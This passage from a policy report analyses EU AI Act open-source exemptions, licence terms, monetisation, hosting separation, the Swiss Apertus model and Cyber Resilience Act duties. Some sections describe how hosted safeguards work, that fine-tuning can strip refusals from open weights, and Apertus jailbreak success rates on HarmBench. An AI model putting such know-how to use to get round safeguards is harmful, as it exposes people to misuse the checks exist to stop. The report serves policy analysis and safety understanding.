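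Moonshot stands to gain far more from its K3 clause than the tens of thousands of euros that an exemption might save. Huxiu, citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services. The licence has a precedent in ordinary software, since MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp rewrote their open licences after cloud companies began selling their products as a service.

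Observers disagree about how many companies the K3 clause affects. The newsletter Interconnected called the threshold "comically low" and argued that almost every cloud platform reselling models exceeds it. But Huxiu noted that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. Both accounts can be true if large cloud companies handle most of the trade and independent sellers are still small.

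In the other direction, Nvidia announced in May 2026 that future releases in four of its model families would use OpenMDW, a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation that covers weights, code, data and documentation together. OpenMDW (2026), the project behind the licence, counted 48 groups of releases from 12 publishers under it by August. Nvidia's announcement came two months before the Commission could begin to fine providers, but the timing is weak evidence that the prospect of fines prompted it. Moonshot and Alibaba tightened their terms in the same summer, and the project presents the licence as a replacement for software licences that fit models badly.

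None of these developers cited the exemption as a reason for changing their terms. It may still have influenced their legal departments' advice, particularly for small models, but the commercial motives are strong enough to explain the changes without it.

### Safety limits in a free licence

In the guidelines' passage on use, the European Commission says that a licence should contain no restrictions except those on attribution and the terms of redistribution. A few paragraphs later, however, it allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and rest on objective criteria that do not unfairly single out particular users. The Commission most likely intends safety terms to be a narrow exception to a general rule of free use.

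Responsible-use licences are the obvious candidates for this exception. They grant the usual open-source rights but forbid listed uses, and they generally require anyone who passes on the model to pass on the same restrictions. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff et al., 2024) counted about 40,000 software and model repositories with such licences at the end of 2023. BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research collaboration, is a prominent example of a model released under one.

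Some of BLOOM's terms fit the exception much better than others. Its licence forbids using the model to predict whether a person will commit a crime, a specific use with a clear connection to fundamental rights. It also forbids giving medical advice, but that ban is harder to call proportionate because it covers well-designed hospital tools as well as unsafe chatbots. A provider could lose the exemption over one excessive term, since the guidelines do not say that the Commission will ignore that term and judge the rest of the licence.

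The European Commission's guidelines also leave unclear whether a provider can require recipients to pass on the safety list and still qualify for the exemption. The Commission wants recipients to be able to release their own versions under different terms, even closed ones, but it also accepts copyleft. A provider could argue that a safety list is a form of copyleft because it requires comparable terms from the next distributor. A cautious provider can avoid the question by keeping the list very short or by switching to the MIT licence, in which case the exemption would have removed a safety measure from the release.

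Many open-source developers would welcome that removal. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source, published a definition for AI in October 2024 (Kazeeva, 2026, *Perspectives for Open Source AI*). It requires that people can use the system for any purpose without asking permission. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original software definition, argued that a licence doesn't have to forbid crime, because criminal law already does. Use restrictions also raise a practical worry. If every developer bans a different set of uses, a company that combines ten components has to check ten lists, and a vague term such as "harm" leaves it unsure which uses are banned.

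Supporters of use limits reply that the law does not forbid everything dangerous or unjust, and that it differs between countries. A licence can rule out automated benefit decisions in a country that has no law against them. It also gives a hosting platform a reason to take down an abusive derivative. These limits should work best on companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect. Someone planning fraud is already willing to break the law and is unlikely to worry about breaching a licence.

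User verification protects a model only until someone who has downloaded it shares it. A provider can ask for a name and affiliation before a download, which may deter some people and leave a record of others. But a qualifying licence must let every user redistribute the model, so the first verified user can lawfully post the weights on a site with no checks.

### Enforcement after the weights are copied

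To enforce a licence, a developer must find the breach, identify the person responsible and sue in a country whose courts will help. It also needs a legal right to rely on, and it is unclear whether copyright, which protects human authorship, covers weights that a computer produced by training. If it does not, the licence may work only as a contract, which binds people who accepted it but may not bind someone who got the file from a third party.

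Developers can do little about breaches of their terms, as the best-known case shows. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Reuters, 2024) described a chatbot that researchers with ties to the Chinese army had adapted from an early Llama model. Meta said that any use by the army was unauthorised and broke its acceptable-use policy, which prohibited military applications, but it could not withdraw the weights. Days later, it announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Allowing one country's military to use a model but not another's would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's demand for criteria that do not unfairly target particular users.

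Developers also remove restrictions through carelessness. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the cases where developers put a model into an application, they dropped restrictive terms by applying a permissive licence. Most of them probably never read the original licence. Later users of those applications had no notice of the restrictions, though the finding does not show that anyone misused the models.

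Commercial clauses are easier to enforce than bans on harmful uses because the companies they affect operate in public. Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, on the day Moonshot published the weights. Moonshot can see who these providers are and ask whether they have an agreement, but it could not get a similar list of people using K3 to write malware.

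Safeguards built into a model's weights are present in every copy. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the model's hacking-related training data before releasing it in October 2026. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta gave its model extra safety training and said the model met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. Users can undo some of these safeguards through fine-tuning, but that takes skill, data and computing power, whereas ignoring a licence takes no effort. A developer that drops its list of forbidden uses to qualify for the exemption therefore gives up less protection than the length of the list suggests.

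### Open-washing

Open-washing means claiming that a model is open without providing what makes openness valuable. An exemption can encourage it by attaching a legal benefit to the label. Kazeeva argues that the AI Act does this by exempting systems under "free and open-source licences" without defining the term precisely, which rewards "openish" systems. The Commission's guidelines have since made the definition more precise for general-purpose models, but they do not cover the exemption for systems.

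The French consultancy inno3's *Open Source and AI* makes a similar complaint and names Llama and Mistral 7B-Instruct as models with restrictive use clauses. Llama is a fair example, although under the guidelines Meta gains no exemption by calling it open source. But Mistral released 7B-Instruct under Apache 2.0, though without the training data, so it doesn't fit the complaint.

*Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024), the main scholarly audit, assessed more than 45 text and image generators on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, documentation, licence and means of access. Many models that their developers called open source were open-weight at best, and information about training and fine-tuning data was often missing. The paper warned that if the law treats the licence as the deciding feature, companies will concentrate their lobbying on that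 one definition. It recommended that regulators assess openness in degrees, across many components.

More recent figures show the same gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (August 2026) compared 16 notable open releases with the OSI's definition, which requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. None of the 16 met that requirement. Mozilla campaigns for open source and chose the releases itself, so the result is little evidence about small research models, some of which are released with their data.

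A model can fail the OSI's definition of open source and still meet the Act's, because the Act requires less information about training data and the Commission accepts narrow safety restrictions that the OSI would reject.

Some developers avoid the open-source label when their terms do not fit it. Moonshot, for example, consistently describes K3 as "open weight", which Willison notes with approval. Developers that claim the exemption on doubtful terms are unlikely to face a public penalty first. In 2026 answers to providers' questions, summarised in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office said it had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expected to continue them after August 2026. It would use its formal powers when those discussions were not enough. A provider may well be able to rewrite a clause in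 private, so other developers with the same clause would learn nothing from the case.

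## The ban on monetisation and the split between free weights and paid hosting

A provider whose licence qualifies for the AI Act's open-source exemptions can still lose them because of how it earns money. Recital 103 excludes AI components that a supplier sells or otherwise monetises, for example by providing technical support or other services, or by using personal data for anything except improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Publishing a model in an open repository is not monetisation in itself, so a developer can upload weights to a commercial site like Hugging Face without losing the exemptions.

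The recital leaves unclear whether a company may give its model away and sell support for it. The European Commission says in its guidelines that a company may do so, as long as buying the support is optional.

### What a provider may charge for

The European Commission regards four arrangements as monetisation:

- a dual licence that is free for academics but not for companies or large users;
- paid support or other services without which the model would not work or be accessible;
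- support, training or maintenance that users must buy to get the model;
- hosting the model only on the provider's own site, where users have to pay or look at advertisements.

The Commission treats compulsory collection of personal data in the same way. A provider may not require people to provide personal data to access, use, modify or redistribute the model, unless it processes the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially.

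Providers may sell optional services if the model stays freely usable without them. The Commission's examples include premium versions with advanced features, update systems, extensions and plug-ins. A company may therefore offer both a free model download and a paid chatbot.

Most of the arrangements that the monetisation ban forbids would also fail the exemption's other conditions. A dual licence breaks the licence condition, and a model available only through a paid website does not have public weights. The ban therefore matters mainly where the licence is free and the weights are public, but the only download page carries advertising or requires personal data.

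The Commission's wording also counts paid services linked to a model's security as monetisation only if the model would not work or be accessible without them. A language model works without a filter for harmful requests, so a provider could publish the weights alone, sell the filter as an optional extra and keep the exemption.

### The stricter draft of April 2025

Three months before the final guidelines, the Commission's AI Office proposed a much stricter rule. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) said the provider should supply the model "along with its associated services" free of charge, and counted technical support as monetisation whether or not users had to buy it.

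| Practice | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Optional paid support | Monetisation, except between microenterprises | Allowed |
| Optional paid hosting | Monetisation, as an associated service | Allowed |
| Personal data | Monetisation if the provider uses data from the model or its services, except solely for security, compatibility or interoperability | Monetisation if users must supply it, except solely for security and without commercial gain |
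| Identity checks before download | No exception for them | Allowed for safety or security, without unfair discrimination |

The change on personal data extends the exemption to some companies and removes it from others. A company whose optional chatbot collects data for advertising would have lost the exemption under the draft but keeps it under the final text. A company that makes users register so that it can study compatibility problems would have kept the exemption under the draft but now loses it.

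Both texts make an exception for transactions between microenterprises, which EU law defines as businesses with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in annual turnover or total assets. Under the draft, the exception would have let an eight-person laboratory sell support to a four-person software studio, but the final text lets anyone sell optional support. The laboratory still could not charge the studio for the model itself, because the licence condition requires free access and has no exception for small firms. The exception is therefore likely to matter only for advertising and personal data.

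### One laboratory, four plans

Suppose a laboratory has trained a language model with 10^24 operations, well below the systemic-risk threshold. The laboratory is considering four ways to release the model, and would use the Apache 2.0 licence for any weights it gives away.

| Plan | Under the final guidelines | Under the April draft |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Free weights plus an optional paid interface | Qualifies | Fails |
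| (b) Free for academics, paid for companies | Fails | Fails |
| (c) Paid hosting only | Fails | Fails |
| (d) Free base model plus a closed premium model | Base qualifies, premium does not | Base doubtful, premium fails |

Plan (a) works only if the free download is complete. Besides the weights and architecture, the laboratory must publish the model's capabilities and limitations, the kinds of input and output it handles, and the technical means for building it into other systems. If the laboratory shipped the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces the model can read, only with the paid interface, the free weights would be useless and the plan would fail. The interface is itself an AI system, so the laboratory must also tell users that they are talking to a machine.

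Under plan (b), the laboratory breaks both the licence condition and the ban on monetisation, and a lower price would not help.

Plan (c) gives the laboratory the most revenue and control but requires it to write the documentation. The laboratory could switch to plan (a) by publishing the weights, but then any cloud company could sell access to the same model for less. Avoiding documentation that probably costs tens of thousands of euros is a poor reason to take that risk.

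Plan (d) saves the laboratory less documentation than it appears to. The laboratory has to document the premium model because its weights are not public. If the premium model is a fine-tuned version of the free one, most of the training the laboratory has to describe is the free model's. The exemption then spares the laboratory little beyond a separate file on the free model. The plan saves more documentation if the two models come from separate training runs.

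The laboratory can carry out plan (a) without setting up a second company, because the organisation that publishes the weights can also sell the interface and keep the income. A developer may still want a separate non-profit for other reasons, such as attracting donors or limiting liability, but under the Commission's reading the ban on monetisation gives it little reason to create one.

### Would the courts agree?

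The Commission's reading does not bind the courts, and the text gives some support to the stricter one. Recital 103 mentions technical support and other services without limiting them to services that users must buy. The AI Office initially read the recital that way. Lawmakers may also have seen no reason to exempt a company that earns well from services around a free model, since it can afford the paperwork as easily as its competitors.

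The arguments against the strict reading are better. None of the conditions in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) concerns optional services. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret articles, but it has long held that a recital cannot justify departing from an article's wording. The strict reading would also exclude many companies that maintain open models for a living, although lawmakers wanted the exemption to encourage innovation and growth.

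A court could instead find that the articles contain no test of monetisation. Advertising and data collection would then no longer affect whether a model is exempt, but the results for the four plans would be the same as under the guidelines. Plan (b) would still fail because of its licence, and plan (c) because the weights are not public.

The strict reading seems unlikely to come before a court soon, because the Commission has no reason to fine a laboratory for plan (a), which its own guidelines allow. The question could still arise if the Commission revised the guidelines, or if a competitor sued in a national court and that court referred the point to the Court of Justice. A laboratory that had relied on the published guidelines would have a strong argument against a fine for its earlier conduct.

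The guidelines remove the reason for a spin-off, but the laboratory would have one if the strict reading prevailed, because it would have to stop selling services or leave the selling to another company. Recital 103 does not specify whose sales count, but it can't sensibly cover sales by unrelated companies, because a qualifying licence lets any company build a business on the model. An unrelated company could therefore sell support without endangering the laboratory's exemption. A subsidiary that passed its profits back to the laboratory would be much harder to defend.

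### Where the safeguards sit

In this report, hosting separation means publishing a model's weights free of charge while the same or another organisation sells access to a running copy. It divides the model's safeguards between the weights and the host.

A request to a hosted model can pass through several checks. The host may first check whether the account is new, unverified or already under suspicion. A filter, often a smaller model trained to recognise harmful requests, then screens the prompt. The main model answers or refuses, and a second filter screens the answer before the user sees it. The host can also keep a log and search it for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as one person asking for a dangerous procedure in twenty harmless-looking steps.

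Anyone who downloads the weights gets the main model's tendency to refuse and the effects of whatever the developer removed from the training data. They don't get the other checks, which the host runs.

Data filtering usually survives fine-tuning better than refusal training does. A user can train away a model's refusals, but to restore what the developer filtered out, the user would have to find that material and train the model on it. However, filtering also removes text that honest users need, and it does little against misuse that relies on ordinary knowledge, such as writing a convincing scam email.

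Under plan (a), the laboratory offers the same model with two levels of protection. Paying customers use it behind filters and account checks, and everyone else gets only the weights. The paid service can help free users, because the laboratory can learn from its logs how people misuse the model and train better refusals into the next release. But the service also gives the laboratory a commercial reason to spend its safety budget on the filters, which protect its own service, rather than on the weights.

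A developer can narrow the gap by publishing a filter as a separate download, as Meta has done with Llama Guard, but the host then has to run it. An 8-billion-parameter filter that checks both the prompts and the answers of a 70-billion-parameter model adds very roughly 10% to 20% to the computation. A host that competes on price may prefer to save that money, and someone running the model at home for a bad purpose will not install the filter.

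### When an independent host runs the model

The AI Act places the duties for a model on its developer, even if the developer uploads the model to someone else's repository. A host that runs an unmodified copy normally has none of those duties, but it may have others depending on what it sells. If it adds a chat interface and offers the result under its own name, it provides an AI system and has to follow the rules on systems. If it only sells API access to other companies, it has neither developed a model nor built a system, and the Act requires very little of it. Other laws, such as data protection law, still apply.

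Only the host can act quickly, because it can usually see the prompts, close accounts and install filters. The developer can do none of this for a copy on another company's computers, and often won't know the copy exists.

The exemption is only partly to blame. Removing it would not create a duty to watch for abuse, because providers of ordinary models do not have to report incidents even without the exemption. But removing it would entitle a host with a chat interface to the information that non-exempt providers must give companies building on their models.

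Supervision is also split between the AI Office, which supervises a chatbot when the same company provides both the chatbot and the model, and national authorities, which generally supervise a chatbot built by an independent host. The European Commission can ask a model's provider to reduce a risk or recall the model from the market. The provider of an open-weight model could respond by taking down its download page, but independent hosts could keep running their copies.

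Contracts can close some of this gap. A developer with an official hosting partner can make filtering and incident reports part of the agreement, but it cannot demand the same from other hosts, because a free licence lets them run the model without the developer's permission.

### Apertus

Apertus, a Swiss language model, is an example of free weights with many separate hosts. Researchers at two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) on the centre's Alps supercomputer. They published the first version in September 2025, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the larger model took 6.74 × 10^24 operations, about two-thirds of the systemic-risk threshold. Version 1.5 followed in July 2026 and can also process images and sound. *Apertus 1.5* (Anchisi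 and Rietz-Pankoke, 2026) states that this version's Apache 2.0 licence allows research and commercial use.

The developers appear to be using the exemption, though they have not said so. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names the institute as the provider of version 1.5. Switzerland is outside the EU, so without the exemption the institute would need an authorised representative in the EU, but it left that field of the form blank. The summary does include eight pages on the training data, which providers must describe even under the exemption.

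The download page for Swiss AI's *Apertus 1.5* raises a small question about monetisation. To get the weights, users must accept the licence and an acceptable-use policy, and share an email address and username with the developers. The Commission allows user verification for safety but treats other compulsory data collection like a charge. Using the addresses to announce a new privacy filter, for example, would not be for the model's security. The Commission is unlikely to pursue two universities over a list of email addresses, but a company that passed the same list to its sales team would be taking a real risk.

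#### Who runs it

Public AI, a non-profit, lets people use Apertus for free. Its announcement, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), describes the organisation as the model's official international deployer and offers the smaller version without a login. The service runs on computing power donated by partners and does not guarantee availability, according to the Apertus page on LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer. CSCS, which helped train Apertus, also hosts it for its own users and Swiss academics, according to another version of the announcement (Rietz-Pankoke, Russo and Anchisi, 2026).

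Several companies also offer Apertus. The telecoms company Swisscom (2025) was among the first to deploy the model, and according to the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus* announcement, Swisscom's business customers can use it on the company's platform. EUrouter's *Apertus 70B Instruct* page lists a price of $0.40 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. Another company runs Apertus behind a gateway with access permissions and an audit log, and its page *EU LLM hosting* states that the developers neither sponsor nor endorse the company. The developers keep their exemption under the Commission's guidelines despite these services, since the weights remain free to download.

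Some organisations host models themselves. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with Apertus, and the Basel news site Bajour runs it locally to prepare political news. The users are employees, so the host knows who they are and misuse is much less of a concern than on a public chat page.

#### What the developers do about safety

Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who developed Apertus, point out that later training can reverse any guardrail in an open-weight model, so they could not rely on refusals to keep dangerous knowledge from users. Instead, they removed toxic text and personal information before training, along with pages whose owners had opted out. The opt-outs serve legal compliance more than safety, and a toxicity filter is poorly suited to removing dangerous knowledge, since a chemistry paper can help someone make a poison without containing any abusive language.

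The developers also decided not to work on resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, because production guardrails would have to provide it. In their own tests on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the larger chat model gave harmful answers to 10.3% of direct requests and 36.2% of those that used known jailbreaks. A host that puts the model online without filters therefore omits part of the safety design that the developers had left to hosts.

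The decision makes sense when the concern is someone who downloads the model with bad intentions, because that person can remove the refusals anyway. It is harder to defend for hosted copies, because a visitor to a public chat page can't fine-tune the model and would need a jailbreak. Better resistance in the weights would therefore protect every host that had not installed its own filters.

Before the first release, the team tested Apertus by hand for dangers such as help with chemical and biological weapons, medical disinformation, and propaganda in less common languages. It found room for improvement but nothing that justified a delay. It also set up a public page for reporting bad outputs and warned that people should deploy Apertus only after extensive alignment and testing for their own use. The Apache licence does not require hosts to follow that advice.

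A promised filter for personal data shows the weakness of this arrangement. In the model card for *Apertus-70B-2509*, the first version, Swiss AI strongly advises users to download, every six months, a filter that would remove personal data from the model's output based on deletion requests sent to the developers. In July 2026, ten months after the release, there was still no filter available, according to the card. Even if the developers publish one, it will protect people only where a host installs it and keeps it up to date.

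#### What the hosts can see

The hosts differ widely in how well they could detect abuse. The gateway with permissions and an audit log lets a business customer trace a harmful request to an employee. Public AI's chat page has no login, so Public AI has no accounts to close and would have to rely on filters or on blocking IP addresses.

Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, added Apertus 1.5 to its AI assistant Lumo in September 2026. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) explains that Lumo protects chats with zero-access encryption, so Proton cannot read the conversations it stores. This is a reasonable choice for an assistant that people may consult about their health or their employer, but it prevents Proton from searching a user's past chats for signs of abuse, which is one of a host's main safeguards. Proton could still filter a prompt while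 the model is processing it.

The Lumo partnership also gave the Apertus team its first feedback from real-world use, a year after the first release. By then people had downloaded the model more than four million times (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). Lumo users can choose to send anonymised comments on the model's answers, and Proton may pass these comments on to the researchers. They should help the team find mistakes and unhelpful refusals. They will reveal much less about deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, because a criminal who gets a useful answer has no reason to report it. Ibrahim (2026) warns in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* that open models could assist such attacks.

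## Foundations, consortia and open-source stewards

Developers sometimes hand an open project to a foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. In 2022, Meta moved PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for training AI models, to a new foundation inside the Linux Foundation. The main attraction is neutrality. Rival companies contribute more readily when none of them can change the licence of the next version, as HashiCorp did with its Terraform software in 2023. A foundation can also outlive the company or research grant that started a project.

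A foundation can take over a project's code, name or model weights. If it controls the code, it decides what goes into the next release. If it owns the name, it can refuse to let altered versions use it, because common open licences such as Apache 2.0 do not grant trademark rights. A foundation could reserve a model's name for hosts that run a safety filter, although other hosts could offer the same weights under another name. Holding the weights gives a foundation very little, since anyone can download them. To retrain the model, it would need the training data, the training code and a computing budget.

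### The provider of a shared model

The AI Act's definition of a provider covers companies, individuals, public authorities and any "other body", so a foundation can be one. Owning the trademark is not enough, because a provider must also have developed the model or had it developed. The European Commission gives examples in its guidelines that settle the most common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Provider |
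|---|---|
| A company trains a model and uploads it to a foundation's repository | The company |
| A foundation has a company train a model and publishes it under the foundation's name | The foundation |
| Several organisations train a model for a consortium, which publishes it | Usually the coordinator, sometimes the consortium itself |

The examples do not include a company that transfers its already published model to a foundation. The company probably remains the provider of that version, because placing a model on the market means making it available for the first time. The foundation would become a provider if it commissioned the training of a new version and published that version under its own name.

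A consortium's coordinator may be responsible for work that other members did. Even if the model qualifies for the open-source exemption, the coordinator has to publish a summary of the training data, and it may have to ask other members what they used. Without the exemption, it also has to document tests that it may not have run. A sensible consortium agreement would require members to provide this information before release and would specify who pays any fine. The partners behind Apertus named a single institute as the provider.

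The AI Act has no lighter category for foundations. A foundation that publishes a systemic-risk model has the same duties as a large company to assess risks and report incidents. A small research body might argue that it never placed its model on the market, because the Act defines that as supply "in the course of a commercial activity". But EU product law counts free supply in a business-related context as commercial, so the argument is stronger for a university group with no business partners than for a foundation whose sponsors build products on its models.

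### Who is an open-source steward

Lawmakers did create a lighter category in a different law, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (CRA, 2024), which sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. The full duties fall on manufacturers, which supply such products commercially. They must assess cybersecurity risks, fix vulnerabilities and support each product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time.

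Many manufacturers build on open-source components that nobody sells. The CRA does not treat the people who publish these components as manufacturers, but it gives some of the organisations behind them a smaller set of duties as open-source stewards. Under the definition quoted on Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*, a steward must:

- be a legal person, such as a company or foundation, and not the software's manufacturer;
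- systematically support the development of specific open-source software on a sustained basis;
- ensure the viability of that software;
- support software intended for commercial activities, such as a component that companies build into their products.

Support includes hosting the source code, running the platform where developers collaborate and steering the project. The Apache Software Foundation and KDE e.V., which supports the KDE desktop software, are "very probably" stewards according to OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA*.

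An organisation can be a steward for one product and a manufacturer for another. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), which summarises the final guidance the Commission adopted in July, explains that a company offering free and paid versions of the same program has a steward's duties for the free version and a manufacturer's duties for the paid one.

Legal form matters more under the CRA than under the AI Act. Software from a non-profit does not count as commercial if the organisation spends all its earnings after costs on non-profit aims. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) gives the example of a free browser that earns money from search-engine partnerships. Its non-profit publisher is not a manufacturer, but a company doing the same thing would be. A company could therefore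 reduce its duties by moving an open-source product into a non-profit, but it would have to give up the profits.

### A steward's duties and dates

A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, effective handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting, according to the start of Article 24 as reproduced in Prighter's *Obligations of open-source software stewards*. The steward must also cooperate with market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products. It may not put the CE marking on the software, because manufacturers use that mark to declare that a product meets EU requirements.

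A steward's reporting duties depend on the kind of support it gives. The European Commission's draft guidance describes three levels:

| What the steward provides | Actively exploited vulnerabilities | Severe security incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Only branding, governance, events or fundraising | No duty to report | No duty to report |
| Also code repositories, version control or signing keys | No duty to report | Must report |
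| Also engineers who write, review or release code | Must report | Must report |

Reports go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to national incident response teams. A steward that learns of an exploited vulnerability but has no duty to report it should still tell the project's maintainers.

Stewards do not face administrative fines, according to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide from the Italian IT company noze. Authorities can still require a steward to correct a breach. A manufacturer that breaches the essential security requirements risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A foundation that is a provider under the AI Act has no such protection from fines.

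The CRA entered into force on 10 December 2024. Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and the main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to the timeline in OSI's *EU AI Act and CRA*. Stewards have to report only because Article 24 extends part of the manufacturers' duty to them. That article is not one of the provisions that started early, so stewards' duty to report appears to begin in December 2027 as well.

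The CRA also allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestation programmes for open-source software. Developers could request and pay for an attestation, but so could users, public administrations or companies that build the software into their products. This could fund security checks for projects that have no income. noze's calendar of CRA milestones, which runs to December 2027, has no date for such a programme.

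### Whether weights count as software

It is unclear whether the CRA covers a file of weights published by itself. The CRA's definition limits software to computer code. In its draft guidance, the European Commission takes this to mean either machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code in a programming language. Weights are neither, because they are numbers that a separate program uses in its calculations. On this reading, a file that contains only weights is not software, but the program that runs the model is.

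One argument for including weights is that they determine most of what a model does, much as instructions do in an ordinary program. Another is that some model files contain executable code. Files in Python's pickle format, long a common way to share models, can run commands when opened, so an attacker can hide malware in them. A manufacturer that sells an app with a model inside must also handle vulnerabilities in the whole product, including the model.

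The European Commission has not settled how the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies to AI models. The January 2026 version of its *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) has no entry on them, and Orrick reports that later guidance may address how the CRA and the AI Act interact. A cautious foundation should assume that the CRA can apply to any code it publishes with a model, such as a tokenizer or a program for running the weights.

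The rules for hosted models are clearer. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the final guidance covers software that users install, but generally not software that runs remotely. A chatbot on a website is therefore usually outside the CRA, although the AI Act applies to it.

The CRA covers a downloadable chat app if its developer supplies it commercially, and a free app can count as commercial if it helps sell something else. The Commission's draft gives the example of a free, open-source VPN app that lets users pay for extra servers. A free chat app that sells access to a larger hosted model looks very similar, so its developer would probably be a manufacturer under the CRA, even if the model in the app qualified for the AI Act's exemption.

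### Who is liable for harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not at fault. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. inno3 considers this the strictest of the three laws' exemptions because it reads the Directive as requiring suppliers both to charge nothing and to stay out of commercial activity. A volunteer should qualify easily, but a company that publishes free weights to attract customers to its paid service may not, even if the AI Act exempts its model from documentation requirements.

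If a company builds excluded software into a product it sells, the company, not the original developer, is liable for defects in that software. Suppose a university group publishes a small speech model outside any commercial activity, and a manufacturer uses it in a bedside alarm that fails to recognise a call for help. An injured patient could claim against the manufacturer under the Directive, but not against the university. The manufacturer therefore has a financial reason to test the model before using it.

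The manufacturer can also be liable for damage caused by a lack of security updates (CRA, Recital 31), so it cannot just wait for the university to fix later problems.

It is uncertain whether weights are a product under the Directive or software under the CRA. The Directive treats "the mere source code of software" as information rather than a product. A court might treat a file of weights the same way, but a finished application that contains them would still be a product.

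### How foundations have responded

Foundations have mostly responded to the CRA by working out its requirements together. Seven of them teamed up on shared guidance, according to TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act*. The Eclipse Foundation's Open Regulatory Compliance (ORC) Working Group began by mapping every article that mentions stewards, which resulted in a 25-page white paper. heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* notes that the paper leaves some questions open, such as how to choose the right national authority in complex cases.

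The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, has published a *Stewards playbook* for organisations that act as open-source stewards. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has helped bring open-source developers into the work of ETSI, a European standards body. According to OSI, ETSI recently published 17 final draft standards for particular types of product for public comment.

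The Linux Foundation's work on AI models has concerned openness more than security. Its GenAI Commons group published the Model Openness Framework, which recommends permissive licences for a model's code, data and documentation, and later drafted the OpenMDW licence, according to Linux Foundation Europe.

Shared guidance saves each foundation from paying for its own legal analysis, but it does not fund software repairs. ENISA found in summer 2026 that small companies were more aware of the CRA than able to comply with it in practice, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu. Foundations that depend on volunteers may well find compliance just as difficult, although their duties are much lighter.

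### Whether stewardship gives safety work a lasting owner

The case for stewardship is reasonable for ordinary software. A company that loses interest in a project can stop answering emails about it, but a steward must have a policy for handling vulnerabilities, and authorities can check whether it does. A foundation can also look for a new maintainer if the main one leaves.

The definition does not require an organisation to remain a steward. The role depends on sustained support, so a foundation that withdraws its support presumably stops being a steward. A manufacturer, by contrast, has to commit to a support period for each product.

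Many projects will never have a steward. OpenSSF's *OSS and the CRA* (2025) calls this "absolutely fine" and notes that not every maintainer is ready for the obligations. heise online reports that most open-source projects have no company or foundation behind them. If such a project also has no manufacturer, the CRA requires no one to handle its vulnerabilities, although companies that use it must still secure their own products.

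The reporting rules also give foundations a small incentive to do less for the projects they support, because a foundation that lends engineers to a project has more to report than one that only manages the project's brand. Few foundations are likely to withdraw engineers for this reason, since they face no fines and the engineers are often the most useful help they give.

inno3 has a related worry about companies, which might prefer to use open-source software without helping to maintain it if contributing brings legal duties. The CRA largely avoids this problem, because people and companies that contribute code without controlling the project have no duties for it. Paying for development does not make the software commercial either. The worry is more justified for a company deciding whether to publish and run a project of its own.

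### Whether stewards can do the work

Stewardship could also place duties on organisations without the staff or money to fulfil them. For ordinary software, this risk is limited because a foundation that provides no technical support mainly needs a policy and someone to deal with authorities and pass on reports.

Much of the expensive work falls on manufacturers. EU lawmakers expect them to check the open-source components they use, fix any vulnerabilities they find, inform the maintainers and, where applicable, share the fix. A popular project could therefore receive fixes from the companies that profit from it.

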